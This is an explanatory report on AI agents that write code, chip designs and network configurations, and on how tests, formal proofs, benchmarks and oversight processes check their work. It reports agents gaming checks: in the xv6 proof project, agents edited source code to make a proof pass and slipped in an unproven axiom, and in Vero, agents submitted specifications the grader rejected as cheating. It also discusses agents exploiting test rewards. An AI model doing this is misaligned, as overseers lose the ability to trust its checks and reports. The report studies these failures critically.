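# AI systems that write software, design chips and configure networks: what they can do and how their work is checked

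## How software, chips and networks are made, and where AI enters

AI systems now write computer programs, help design integrated circuits (chips), and propose or apply changes to computer network settings. Other technical systems depend on software, chips and networks. A card payment, for example, needs software to read the card, chips to run the software, and a network to reach the bank. Most of these AI systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and can produce program code as readily as English. Engineers had established ways of making and checking each kind of product long before these models arrived, and they mostly use the models within those processes.

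### Software

A software project starts from a requirement, for example that customers who forget their password can get an emailed reset link that expires after an hour. A specification states what an artefact must do, precisely enough to check the artefact against it. Many projects never write a full one, and programmers use their judgement to fill the gaps. The programmer writes code, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions, rejecting anything that breaks the programming language's rules.

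Teams then test the code with short programs that run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for the reset link might request a link, move the clock forward by 61 minutes and confirm that the link fails. Teams keep their old tests and run them again after every change, because changes often break things that used to work. Programmers call this a regression.

The programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code repository. Colleagues read it, ask for corrections, and approve it or turn it down. Once someone merges the change into the repository, deployment puts the new version on the servers or phones where people use it. If the change causes problems, the team can revert, or undo, it.

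None of these steps is specifically meant to find vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker make a system do what it should not. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft framework from the US standards agency, states that few models of the development process cover security in detail, so teams usually have to add secure practices themselves.

### Chips

A chip specification states what the chip must compute, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers turn it into register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in a language called Verilog. RTL code looks like a program, but it describes hardware by specifying which values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. A simulator runs the RTL code on an ordinary computer, so engineers can test the logic before any hardware exists.

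From there much of the work passes to electronic design automation (EDA), the software that engineers use to design, simulate, lay out and check chips. Synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Placement decides where the circuit's blocks and cells sit on the chip, and routing draws the wires. Each step can introduce errors, so engineers check between steps. For instance, an equivalence checker can show that a netlist still computes the same thing after an optimiser has rearranged it. This is an example of formal verification, which uses software to prove mathematically that an artefact meets a specification in every case the model covers.

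The last set of checks is called signoff. Engineers confirm that signals arrive before the next clock tick, that the layout obeys the factory's rules, such as those on wire spacing, and that it still matches the circuit it came from. The company then sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

A good design can still fail because of the files that accompany it. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents for chip design, gives the example of a placement and routing run that receives the correct netlist but an out-of-date file of timing constraints, which can result in a layout that violates its timing.

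### Networks

A network operator begins with an intent, such as allowing only the finance office to reach the payroll servers. Engineers turn the intent into a network configuration, the settings on routers, switches and firewalls that determine where traffic may go. Each device has its own settings, written in its manufacturer's command language. The routers then exchange messages under routing protocols, and each computes its best routes from what its neighbours have sent. Together, these computations produce the data plane, the forwarding behaviour that results from the configuration but that no engineer wrote out line by line.

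An engineer can get every command right by the manufacturer's grammar and still get the behaviour wrong. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case where the goal is to control which path traffic takes to certain addresses. The engineer must write a list that matches the addresses and a second setting that refers to the list and adds a penalty to the routes. The engineer must also choose the right router, the right port, incoming or outgoing route messages, and the size of the penalty. A mistake in any of these can send traffic the wrong way. Many different configurations produce the same behaviour, so there is no single correct text to compare the answer with.

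RCR Wireless, a telecoms trade site, dates "intent-based networking" to the mid-2010s. In this approach, engineers write the outcome they want as a formal statement, and software converts it into device settings. With language models, engineers can also describe the outcome in ordinary English. Vendors now offer agents that range from giving advice to changing the network on their own. Letting an agent make changes calls for some care, because a command typed into a live router usually takes effect at once. Careful operators first try a change in a laboratory or in a network emulator, which runs copies of the routers' software, connected as in the real network.

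### The propose-and-check loop

In the simplest arrangement, a model writes the code, Verilog or configuration in one go, and then an engineer takes over. More commonly now, the model works in a loop. It proposes something, a conventional tool (a compiler, simulator or network emulator) returns an error or a score, and the model revises. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) calls the one-shot system a generator and the looping one an agent.

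In software the looping system is a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them, run commands and react to the results over many steps. The model itself only outputs text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, the coding agent made by OpenAI:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools available, rules about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the user's request.
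2. The model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool, for example a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the output is a request, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model outputs a message with no request in it.

If the command ran the compiler and produced an error, the error message is now part of the prompt, and the model can use it in the next attempt. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides Claude Code's version of this cycle into gathering context, acting, and verifying the result, for example by running tests. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so when a long job passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version, which the agent then relies on for what it did earlier.

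Chip agents work on the same principle, with simulators and synthesis tools in place of the compiler. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a similar loop for software-defined networking (SDN), in which central software controls a network's devices. A verifier builds the target network in an isolated software environment, applies the proposed configuration and returns a pass or fail, with a report of which ports are up, which neighbouring routers have made contact and which endpoints can reach each other. The agent turns each failure into an instruction for the next prompt. If a port is missing, the instruction is to attach it; if endpoints cannot reach each other, it is to correct the addresses or the way routes spread. After a failed attempt, the verifier rebuilds the network from scratch so that earlier mistakes cannot affect later trials.

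The loop can end in different ways. GraphCue stops successfully only when the verifier returns a pass. An ordinary session with a coding agent stops when the model's output indicates that the job is done. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says the user then gets back something the agent "believes works" and has to check it. A third design, which O'Reilly's *Loop engineering* describes for both Codex and Claude Code, lets the user write a stopping condition, such as that all the tests in a folder pass. In Claude Code, a separate small model judges after every turn whether the condition holds, so the model that wrote the code does not grade it. Even the strictest stopping rule is only as reliable as the tests or proofs behind it, which have their own limits.

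### Models that write and programs that search

Some AI used in chip design searches for good layouts instead of writing text. Placement means positioning the very large number of parts in a netlist so that the wires stay short without crowding. A program can give any layout a numerical score, so an optimiser can try one layout after another to improve the score. Some optimisers use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error from the scores of their earlier choices. EDA companies released tools of this general kind in the early 2020s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, and engineers still supplied the design, the constraints and the targets. Google's AlphaChip also does placement, arranging the blocks of an existing circuit rather than designing the circuit itself.

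A language model is a poor fit for that job. Geometry does not translate well into a sequence of words, as Youngman and colleagues point out, and training a model to predict the next word rewards plausible text, whether or not it is physically correct. In the later stages of chip design, language models therefore mostly write the scripts that drive the layout tools and interpret the resulting logs and timing reports. The two kinds of AI can still work together on one chip, since an agent can launch an optimiser, read its report, change the settings and launch it again. But how well one performs is not much evidence of how well the other does, so a model's ability to write excellent Verilog does not show that a learned placement method beats the older ones.

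### What a late error costs

Software is usually easier to repair than chips or networks. The team writes a patch or reverts the change, then deploys again, sometimes within minutes. But an attacker may already have exploited the vulnerability, and devices stay exposed if their owners never install the patch.

A chip can't be corrected this way after it is manufactured. Verilog has two symbols for assigning a value, one that takes effect immediately and one that waits until the end of the time step. Choosing the wrong one can give code that compiles and passes simulation but fails in the manufactured chip. If nobody notices the error before tape-out, the company has to correct the design and pay for a new manufacturing run, called a "re-spin". According to Youngman and colleagues, a re-spin costs millions of dollars and causes a delay of several months.

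Re-spins, or repeat manufacturing runs, are also normal. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey by Siemens EDA, which makes verification tools, found that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with the first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most needed several runs, even though checking takes up roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA. The survey does not establish why the success rate fell, and Siemens EDA does not claim that it does.

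A network error can disable the means of repairing it. On 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, deleted a filter from some routers while tidying up configuration files. Routing information flooded the core routers, which crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls, and restoring it took 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), published by the Canadian regulator, explains much of the delay. The network that engineers used to reach broken equipment depended on the same core, so they had to travel to the routers. Their phones also ran on Rogers, and the company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors. Because the engineers lacked the error logs and several changes had been made that night, they needed about 14 hours to work out which one to undo.

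Facebook had suffered a similar outage in October 2021. According to Facebook (2021), a command issued during routine maintenance to measure spare capacity on its internal backbone took down every backbone connection and cut off its data centres worldwide. News reports summarised by Communications of the ACM said that staff could not log on to internal tools and engineers could not get into the data centres to fix the fault. Both outages predate today's agents, but they are a fair guide to what an agent's bad command could do, since a router executes a command the same way whether a person or an agent typed it.

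### What counts as oversight

Almost every company that uses AI to write software, design chips or configure networks says that the work is overseen. This means little unless we know who or what checks the work, against which specification, and with what power to stop it.

Software teams can block unapproved changes automatically. GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, lets a team protect the main copy of its code so that nobody can merge a change until reviewers have approved it and certain automatic checks have run. Under the rules in GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check must have the status "successful", "neutral" or "skipped", so a skipped check does not block the merge. A team can also choose to have an approval lapse when someone adds new code after the review. Without that setting, an approval can cover code that the reviewer never saw.

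The agents also work under restrictions, which have similar gaps. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, a confined environment with limited access to files and the network. But the sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex, and Bolin notes that tools users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

In chip design, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a netlist optimised by an agent is accepted only once the next tool or engineer finds that it meets the requirements of the next stage, even if the agent has reported success. If equivalence checking fails, the physical-design stage rejects the netlist. Letting the recipient decide whether to accept the work, rather than relying on the producer's report, is a good rule for software and networks too.

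Rogers had a checking process that could have stopped the change that caused the outage. The process initially rated the whole upgrade as high-risk. After the first five phases went well, an algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth to "low", so that phase no longer required extra scrutiny, higher-level approvals or a laboratory test. The remaining audit did not flag the deletion.

In a more recent case, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country for more than four hours on 13 November 2026, after a contractor replaced a router at a small site in Arkansas and the network flooded itself with connection attempts. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that 17 of the 22 centres that control traffic between airports became unstable. AI does not appear to have caused the failure. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems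 That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* describes a combination of causes, including a faulty cable and an unneeded default setting. Here, too, past success had made people less cautious. Crews had installed 68 such devices without trouble, so officials did not regard this one as especially risky.

An FAA technician was at the site that day. Scripps News' *Sources dispute FAA's account of oversight before nationwide ground stop* reports that, according to people who spoke to CNN, the technician was there to unlock the door. In March 2025, a memo had replaced contractors' "requests" to do maintenance with "notifications", so that work would go ahead without FAA approval. The agency denies that this reduced oversight, and its liaison staff still assessed the notices, but it has since confirmed that the escort is not present while the contractor works. Someone who is on site but has no specification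 to check the work against and no authority to refuse it is not overseeing it in the sense that matters for AI-made changes.

### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on how well this checking works is plentiful but uneven. Theory can determine what a test or a proof could establish in principle. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, allow clean comparisons between models, but their problems are often tidier than real work. Replication shows whether others can reproduce a published result. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, such as the effect of a prompt on the security of the code. Trials and surveys of engineers measure what people do with the tools and what they think of them, which may differ. Observation of code in companies and public repositories comes closest to ordinary practice, but it depends on provenance, the record of who or what wrote each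 part, which is often missing. Makers' reports cover chips and networks that outsiders can't inspect, but they come from firms with a commercial interest in the results. Records of failures show what can go wrong, but not how often. Laws and standards establish who is responsible for a failure, whether or not the checks they require would have caught it.

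## What tests and proofs can establish about machine-made work

### What a passed test shows

A passed test shows that a program gave the expected output for one input on one occasion. How much this reveals about other inputs depends on how the tester chose that one.

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random, independently of each other, from the same mix that real users send. Let p be the unknown share of inputs on which the program fails. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean run would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw that line at a probability of 5%, so the borderline value of p satisfies

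(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% means that a tester who always uses this rule will set the bound too low at most about one time in twenty. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such research, warns that seeing no harmful events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless.

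After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail 3 million times a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the tester would need 3 billion tests without a failure.

When a system must almost never fail, testing it long enough to confirm its reliability is impractical. Butler and Finelli, in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a required failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively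 modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

Ordinary test suites don't meet the conditions of the rule, because programmers pick inputs by hand, often ones they expect to cause trouble. This is a good way to find errors, but it doesn't put a bound on the failure rate. In the propose-and-check loop, an agent revises its code until a fixed set of tests passes. This fits the code to those tests, so passing them is even weaker evidence that it will work on new inputs. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that using tests as training rewards can encourage agents to exploit the testing program instead of doing the task.

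### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a program fails on the tester's mix of inputs, but an attacker doesn't draw from that mix. A login program might accept the correct password and also, by mistake, one particular string of eight bytes. There are 2⁶⁴ such strings, about 18 billion billion, so a tester trying a billion a second would need more than 500 years to try them all. Random testing would almost certainly find no failures, and the true failure rate would be close to zero, but an attacker who had read the code could send that string and get in every time.

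An attacker needs only one failing input, and random tests can't rule one out unless they cover every input. Smarter search methods, such as generating inputs that reach code no earlier test has run, find many vulnerabilities, but an unsuccessful search doesn't show that there are none.

### Checking every case

Formal verification replaces the sample with an argument about all the cases. The method depends on the artefact.

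**Model checking** suits systems that move between a limited number of states. Suppose two processors share a memory connection, and a circuit decides which one may use it. The engineer describes the possible states (which processors are requesting access and which has it) and the steps between them, then writes the property to check, which is that the two processors never have access at once. The tool starts from the power-on state and finds every state reachable in one step, then every state reachable from those, until no new ones appear. If no state breaks the property, the property holds for every run of the model, however long. If one does, the tool prints the steps that lead to it, and the engineer can replay them.

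A circuit can have too many states to check one by one. With 100 one-bit registers, it can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Tools therefore use formulas to represent huge sets of states at once, or check only a limited number of steps. If a tool checks only the first 50 steps, the result covers only those steps. With either method, the engineer assumes that the model matches the real circuit and that the circuit's surroundings behave as described. Network verifiers use related methods to work out where traffic can go.

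**Equivalence checking** compares two versions of a circuit, such as the original and an optimised one. The tool feeds the same inputs to both and joins each pair of matching outputs with a gate that gives 1 when they differ. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true, to look for an input that produces a 1. If there is none, the circuits agree on every input. A 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ possible input combinations, too many to try individually, but the solver can rule out large groups of them in one deduction. For circuits with memory, the tool typically also pairs up the registers and checks that each pair always receives the same next value. Equivalence checking doesn't establish that the original is correct. If the original adds where it should subtract, an optimised version that also adds will pass.

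Machine-checked proofs can handle programs whose inputs have no fixed size. For example, the specification of a program that finds the largest number in a list has a precondition (the list isn't empty) and a postcondition (the result is in the list, and nothing in the list is larger). The program goes through the list, remembering the largest number so far. The proof uses a statement called a loop invariant: after i numbers, the remembered number is the largest of the first i. This is true after the first number. If it is true after i numbers, it is still true after the next one, because the program keeps the larger of that number and the remembered one. At the end of the list, the invariant implies the postcondition, so the program is correct for non-empty lists of any length.

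In verification languages such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer supplies the invariants and an automatic solver fills in most of the reasoning. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle need a more explicit proof, and a small trusted program checks every step. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, covers both styles. Either way, the result depends on the checker, the specification, and the compiler or the mathematical model of the machine.

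### A proved operating system

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, applied machine-checked proof to xv6, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and runs everything else). Working with Claude Code, they proved that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the screen can show only those words or one of a set of permitted errors. The theorem covers every possible timing of the processor cores and a power cut at any moment.

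The kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each line of code, but nobody has to read them because Rocq checks them. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

The researchers clearly state the theorem's limits. The theorem assumes that Rocq and the hardware model are correct. It restricts what the system may print but doesn't guarantee that it prints anything, so they also ran xv6 to confirm that it does. It doesn't rule out one running program leaking data to another.

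The agents also tried workarounds when they couldn't prove a claim about the function that allocates file records. In one attempt, an agent changed the xv6 source so that the proof would go through, but this failed because it had no permission to change the official source. In another, an agent added the missing fact as an axiom, a statement assumed without proof, but the axiom appeared in an automatic report of every axiom behind the main theorem. The claim turned out to be unprovable because a different function had a bug.

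### The specification gap

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not capture what anyone wanted. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no item in the output be larger than any item after it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items to be out of order. A proof checker would be right to accept the program.

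Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't fix this, because a program could return a list of zeros. The missing condition is that every value occurs in the output exactly as many times as in the input. For the input 3, 1, 3, the empty list now fails because it doesn't contain two 3s, and the only acceptable output is 1, 3, 3. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for any list of numbers.

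These conditions still don't cover everything a user might need from sorting. If a program sorts customer records by surname, two customers called Smith can appear in either order, so users who expect them to keep their original order need a further condition. The specification also doesn't limit how long the program may take.

A specification can also be wrong because it is too strict. Harmonic, which makes the theorem-proving system Aristotle, describes an example in *Aristotle Learns to Code*. A program had to return the most frequent numbers in a list, and its specification required a particular order for numbers that occurred equally often. For the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, the program's answer broke that requirement. Aristotle proved that the program did not meet its specification, but someone still had to decide which of the two was wrong.

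### When one model writes the code, the tests and the specification

A check is most useful when it doesn't share the errors of the thing it checks. For example, suppose a password-reset link should expire an hour after the system sends it, but a model misreads the requirement and starts the hour when the customer opens the email. If the same model writes the test, the test may start its clock at the same moment and pass. If the model also writes the specification, a proof may succeed as well, even though the link expires at the wrong time.

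Long before language models, engineers proposed making software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. This works well if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify that assumption at the reliability such systems need. There is even less reason to assume independent failures when one model checks its own work.

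Experiments show that tests can miss faults when models write them after producing or seeing faulty code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) had models write tests after they had produced faulty code. Fault detection was 14%, significantly lower than for tests generated independently of the code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models saw buggy code, only 2.98% of their tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. Many tests instead passed on the buggy version and failed on the corrected one, because they treated the bug as correct behaviour.

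A test needs the right expected answer as well as an input that triggers the fault. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that when models were given such inputs and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, their tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults. The models often got the expected answer wrong.

Formal specifications written by a model can repeat the errors in faulty code in the same way. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines cases where a verifier accepted incorrect code because of the specification a model had written for it. These cases were far less common than failed verifications. For each of the three models, more than half of them (82% for GPT-5.5) occurred because the faulty code had misled the model, not merely because the specification was too weak.

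Agents' reports on their own checks have the same weakness. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, built programs that check the answers of automatic solvers. Independent checks caught several serious faults, including a checker that could print the wrong verdict. The agent's own checks had passed in every case.

The obvious remedy is to write the tests and specification from the requirement before the code exists, preferably with someone other than the code's author writing them. Some companies already limit people to this role. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes how people at the security software company StrongDM design the specifications and choose the test scenarios, while agents write, test and ship the code without human review. This preserves some independence, but that independence now depends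 entirely on the specifications and scenarios.

### How well models write proofs

Benchmarks for verified code differ in how much the model has to produce. *P³* (2026) compares them and separates those that require only a proof from those that also require the code, or both the code and the specification. A high score on a proof-only benchmark is not evidence that a model can turn a customer's request into verified software.

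Progress on small problems has been very fast. In DafnyBench, a model must supply the proof hints removed from 782 Dafny programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) puts the original best score at about 68% and a later one at about 89%. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) reached 92.7% in *AxDafny*. Success also depends on the verification language. On 157 tasks in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded on 76.4% in Dafny and only 30.7% in Verus.

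*Verina* (2025) has 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a reference program, a specification and tests. The best model at the time wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, and a proof for only 3.6%. Aristotle later proved 160 of the reference programs correct and showed that 23 did not meet their specifications. By October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues had built a system called EasyProver around an off-the-shelf Anthropic model, and it resolved all 189 tasks by either proving or disproving that each program met its specification. EasyProver also resolved 597 of the 600 tasks in another benchmark, drawn from existing verification projects, on which the specialised provers in the original study had managed at most 3%.

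AI systems had already solved nearly all the problems in these benchmarks, so Ganguly and colleagues made a harder one. Agents wrote solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, a language often used for systems software. A tool translated them into Lean, and the researchers confirmed that both versions gave the same outputs on test inputs. Other agents then wrote properties for the programs to satisfy. The proofs had to cover details that tidier benchmarks leave out, such as numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. Given half an hour per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements, from 66.7% of those about easy puzzles to 37.6% of those about hard ones.

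Some of the statements the system did not prove may be false. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a successful proof is reliable evidence, but an attempt can fail because the specification is bad, the prover is weak or the problem is too hard.

Whole projects are harder still. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) converted 43 real software repositories into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had to write the code and prove every specification in a repository within 90 minutes. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, finished 27 of the 43 repositories. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but one unproved specification can hide an error that affects everything else. The hardest specifications usually described properties of the whole system, and proving them required a chain of intermediate results. The grader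 also rejected 14% of this agent's unfinished specifications as attempts to cheat. Agents may soon finish more than 27 repositories, given how quickly they improved on earlier benchmarks.

### How often the specifications are wrong

At least for small programs, the specifications are now a bigger worry than the proofs. In CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks, a model must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a human-written reference, then write code and prove the code correct. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI agents to audit the benchmark and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted them all.

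Some of the errors were misunderstandings of the task, but more came from the notation. In 15 cases the author wrote "P and Q" but meant "if P, then Q". For the largest-number program, the "and" version is "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number". No program can satisfy this for an empty list, because the first half is false whatever the program returns. The intended "if" version allows any result for an empty list.

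In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one task from start to finish. Sosso and colleagues completed up to 59 by the same standard, though with newer models and better tools. When they dropped the comparison with the reference specifications and excluded four impossible tasks, the best agent completed 96.2% with specifications that the agents judged valid. That figure is less certain because it relies partly on the agents' own judgement, although the researchers inspected the results. More troubling, the agents also proved code correct against many of the flawed reference specifications (34 in Claude's case), so proving the code exposed only about half of the flawed ones.

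Some "verified" programs have almost no specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system for generating Dafny code and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On one standard set of programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answer was right. The example given to the model also lacked a postcondition, so the result is more a warning about the 99.1% figure than a measure of what the model could do.

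Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires a postcondition tied to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. If the tests and the translation into Rust were correct, the most likely explanation is that the specifications were wrong or too weak.

Testing the specification itself helps catch errors in it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests specifications with inputs that competitors on a programming site had used to break each other's solutions. One model's specifications passed 77% of the time when they only had to accept correct answers, but 58% when they also had to reject wrong ones. Another language model, used as the judge, missed errors that these tests exposed.

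### Should proof be the main form of oversight?

*Provably Safe AI* proposes that a person write the specification, an AI system write the code and a proof that the code meets it, and a small program check the proof. The person then needn't trust the AI system or read its code. This becomes more attractive as the amount of code grows, because no reviewer could carefully read large programs as fast as agents now write them. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks for under $20,000, without a proof that it was correct.

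AI has made proofs much cheaper to write, but deciding what to prove still takes skilled people. Cost used to be the decisive objection to proofs because people had to write them, and *RAIN* (2026) reports that in large projects they are often as long as the code or much longer. RAIN's own proof-writing system cost 17% less than one general coding agent and 49% less than another, with similar success rates. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that at the speed of AI development, checking proofs by machine pays for itself, but that conclusion comes from its author's own project and needs confirmation elsewhere. The xv6 proof took a lot of expert time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

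Existing code is harder to verify. The xv6 proof is encouraging because it needed few changes to the code beyond bug fixes, even though nobody designed xv6 to be verified. But xv6 is small, and its intended behaviour is well understood. A company with millions of lines of old software may have no one who knows everything the software is supposed to do. If a model infers the specification from the code, it may turn old bugs into requirements. When a model translates or tidies up a program, the old version can serve as the specification. A proof that the new version behaves the same way rules out regressions, but it also means that every existing error remains.

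A proof can't cover a property nobody thought to state, and this objection has no general answer. In five of the Vero runs, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code was correct and met every specification, because none of them required efficiency. In a payment system, the missing property might be speed, or a requirement that response times reveal nothing about a customer's password. Engineers can discover such properties through tests under realistic conditions, reviews and attempts to break the system, and then add them to the specification.

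## Benchmarks of software and circuit code

Most benchmarks of AI-written programs and circuits check the code with tests rather than proofs, because tests are easier to write and don't need a formal specification. These benchmarks therefore count code as correct even if it has bugs that the tests miss.

### How a repository benchmark works

The earliest coding benchmarks had a model write one short function from a description. A repository benchmark gives an agent a whole project and a real problem to fix in it. The best known, SWE-bench, uses GitHub issues, which are bug reports and feature requests. Its creators chose issues that programmers had already resolved and saved the project's code as it stood before each fix. The agent gets this code and the text of the issue, but not the programmer's fix or the tests that came with it.

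Suppose users report that a calendar program crashes on 29 February birthdays. The agent must find the code that works out birthdays, perhaps among thousands of files, and submit a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader applies the patch and runs the hidden tests. Some of these, such as a test that adds a leap-day birthday, fail on the frozen code and pass once the programmer's fix is in place. Others pass before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken features that already worked. The agent gets credit only if both kinds pass, but its patch doesn't have to resemble the programmer's.

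### One try, several tries, every try

Language models choose their output partly at random, so a model can solve a task on one try and fail on the next. Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. To estimate it, they run n tries, count the successes c, and work out how often k tries picked at random from the n would include a success. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k tries from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so

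pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model solves a task in 3 of 10 tries, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/10, or 30%. Of the 252 ways to pick five of those tries, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

That 92% is an estimate from a small sample. If the model's true success rate were 30%, five new tries would include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The formula is correct on average over many sets of ten tries, but its estimate from any one set can be inaccurate.

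If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only about a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of succeeding on all five. The same model can therefore look very strong or very weak depending on which figure its maker publishes.

Pass@5 is the right figure when a reliable check can pick out the correct try. A proof checker can do this, so a theorem-proving system can fail many times and still be useful. When an agent works unsupervised, nobody picks the best of five tries. The 30% figure applies if the agent has one job to do, and the 0.2% figure applies if it has to get five such jobs right in a row. Snorkel AI (2026) now reports a figure of the second kind for its repository benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. This figure, "pass^3", is the share of tasks that a model solves on all three tries. Outside coding, IBTimes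 UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts.

Testers have to measure the share of tasks a model solves on every try, because they can't calculate it from an average score. The research institute METR gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its average was around 50%. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every try at every task, it would have succeeded five times out of five on only 3% of the tasks, but it did so on at least a third. Such a model is more consistent than its average suggests, but this helps only if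 the user knows in advance which tasks it can do.

### Where coding agents stood in late 2026

By mid-2026 the best models could solve almost all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people had screened for fairness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June, according to R&D World (2026).

Its successor, SWE-bench Pro, has harder tasks. In 2025, when most of the top models scored over 70% on the Verified version, Scale Labs found that the best two scored about 23% on Pro. By November 2026, makers were reporting scores as high as 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026). Scale AI also tests models itself, using the same harness for each, and the top score in those tests was 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1. The two lists cover different models, so the gap between their top scores doesn't measure how much a well-tuned harness helps.

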